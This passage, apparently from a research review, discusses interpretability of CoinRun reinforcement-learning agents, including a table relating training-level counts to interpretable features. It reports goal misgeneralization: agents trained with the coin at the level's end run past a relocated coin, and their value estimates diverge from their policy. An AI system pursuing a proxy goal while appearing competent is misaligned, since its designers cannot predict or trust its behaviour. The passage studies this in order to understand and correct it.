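To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks for each of seven different numbers of training levels. Two researchers rated eight features per network, without being told how many levels the network was trained on. The raters considered whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects, and whether its value scores made sense. The table gives completion averaged over the two networks, and interpretability averaged over all four combinations of network and rater.

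| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8% to 52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3% to 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0% to 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8% to 45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8% to 90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0% to 90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0% to 96.3% |

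All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so those trained on few levels had not simply failed to learn the game. In a network trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly during each level and the features responded to irrelevant background objects. The network had apparently memorised how many timesteps were left.

The overall trend is large, but the ratings are subjective. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75% interpretable. Hilton and colleagues point out that the raters could partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graph. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. They describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven". The experiment also can't separate the effects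 of variety and of playing well on new levels, because the two increased together.

The hypothesis is a reason for caution about the results in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025). Pandev trained five kinds of agent on only 10 levels of CoinRun, for 1 million timesteps each, and made no interventions. Pandev reports that the heat maps of an agent rewarded for curiosity gradually focused on platform edges and collectible objects, but with so few levels, the agent may have memorised where these things were. The study also compares how well images from each agent's play can be compressed and rebuilt, but a separate network did the compressing, so the results describe what the agents encountered more than what they represented.

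### What happened when the coin moved

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, next to a wall, so an agent that runs to the end will collect the coin whether or not the coin affects its actions. For the same reason, removing the coin feature from the weights would probably have changed little. Testing the coin's influence requires levels where the coin is somewhere else.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues built such levels for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training. The network that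 Hilton and colleagues published behaved the same way.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the main result and found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins anywhere in a new level.

The coin may still have a small effect on the policy. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple rule that moved right and jumped at random. They were promoting their own training method, and attributed the difference to the trained agent's skill at surviving. Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline, the rate at which an agent would run into an invisible coin. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible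 one, which suggests that it was slightly attracted to coins.

In the original study, coins had positive value scores. When researchers used the same tools on levels with moved coins, the coins generally no longer had positive scores, and no feature detected coins regardless of their surroundings. A commenter pointed out several weaknesses in this comparison. The new levels came from a later version of CoinRun without the speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only unfamiliar thing in the images. The researchers also used the new levels both to choose the features and to compute the scores, so the original coin direction might still have had a small positive score without being chosen. If its score did fall, the feature might have become less active, or later layers might have responded to it less.

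Langosco and colleagues then compared the value estimates of one of their own agents on 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference to the value at any stage of a level, but the value was much higher near the end. Gradient maps of the pixels were less informative. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the signs of the gradients were hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. From the maps alone, the researchers could conclude only that the wall seemed more important than the coin.

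Both results fit the earlier example, in which the coin and the wall always appear together, so a network can divide credit between them in many ways. Value scores from ordinary levels can correctly describe that division, but they can't show what the agent will do when the two are apart.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent's policy diverged from its value function. The value was highest just before the wall, where the coin would normally be. An analyst predicting the agent's behaviour from its value scores would have expected it to stop there, but it kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases.

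This matters for later studies that examine only a value function, such as *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), which studies an agent trained for 10 billion timesteps on Crafter, a survival game. The researchers changed one part of the observation at a time. A visible diamond affected the value differently depending on whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to collect it, and the value of nearby water depended on how much the agent had already drunk. These interventions are better evidence than heat maps of what the value function depends on. Showing that the agent acts on this knowledge would require testing its policy.
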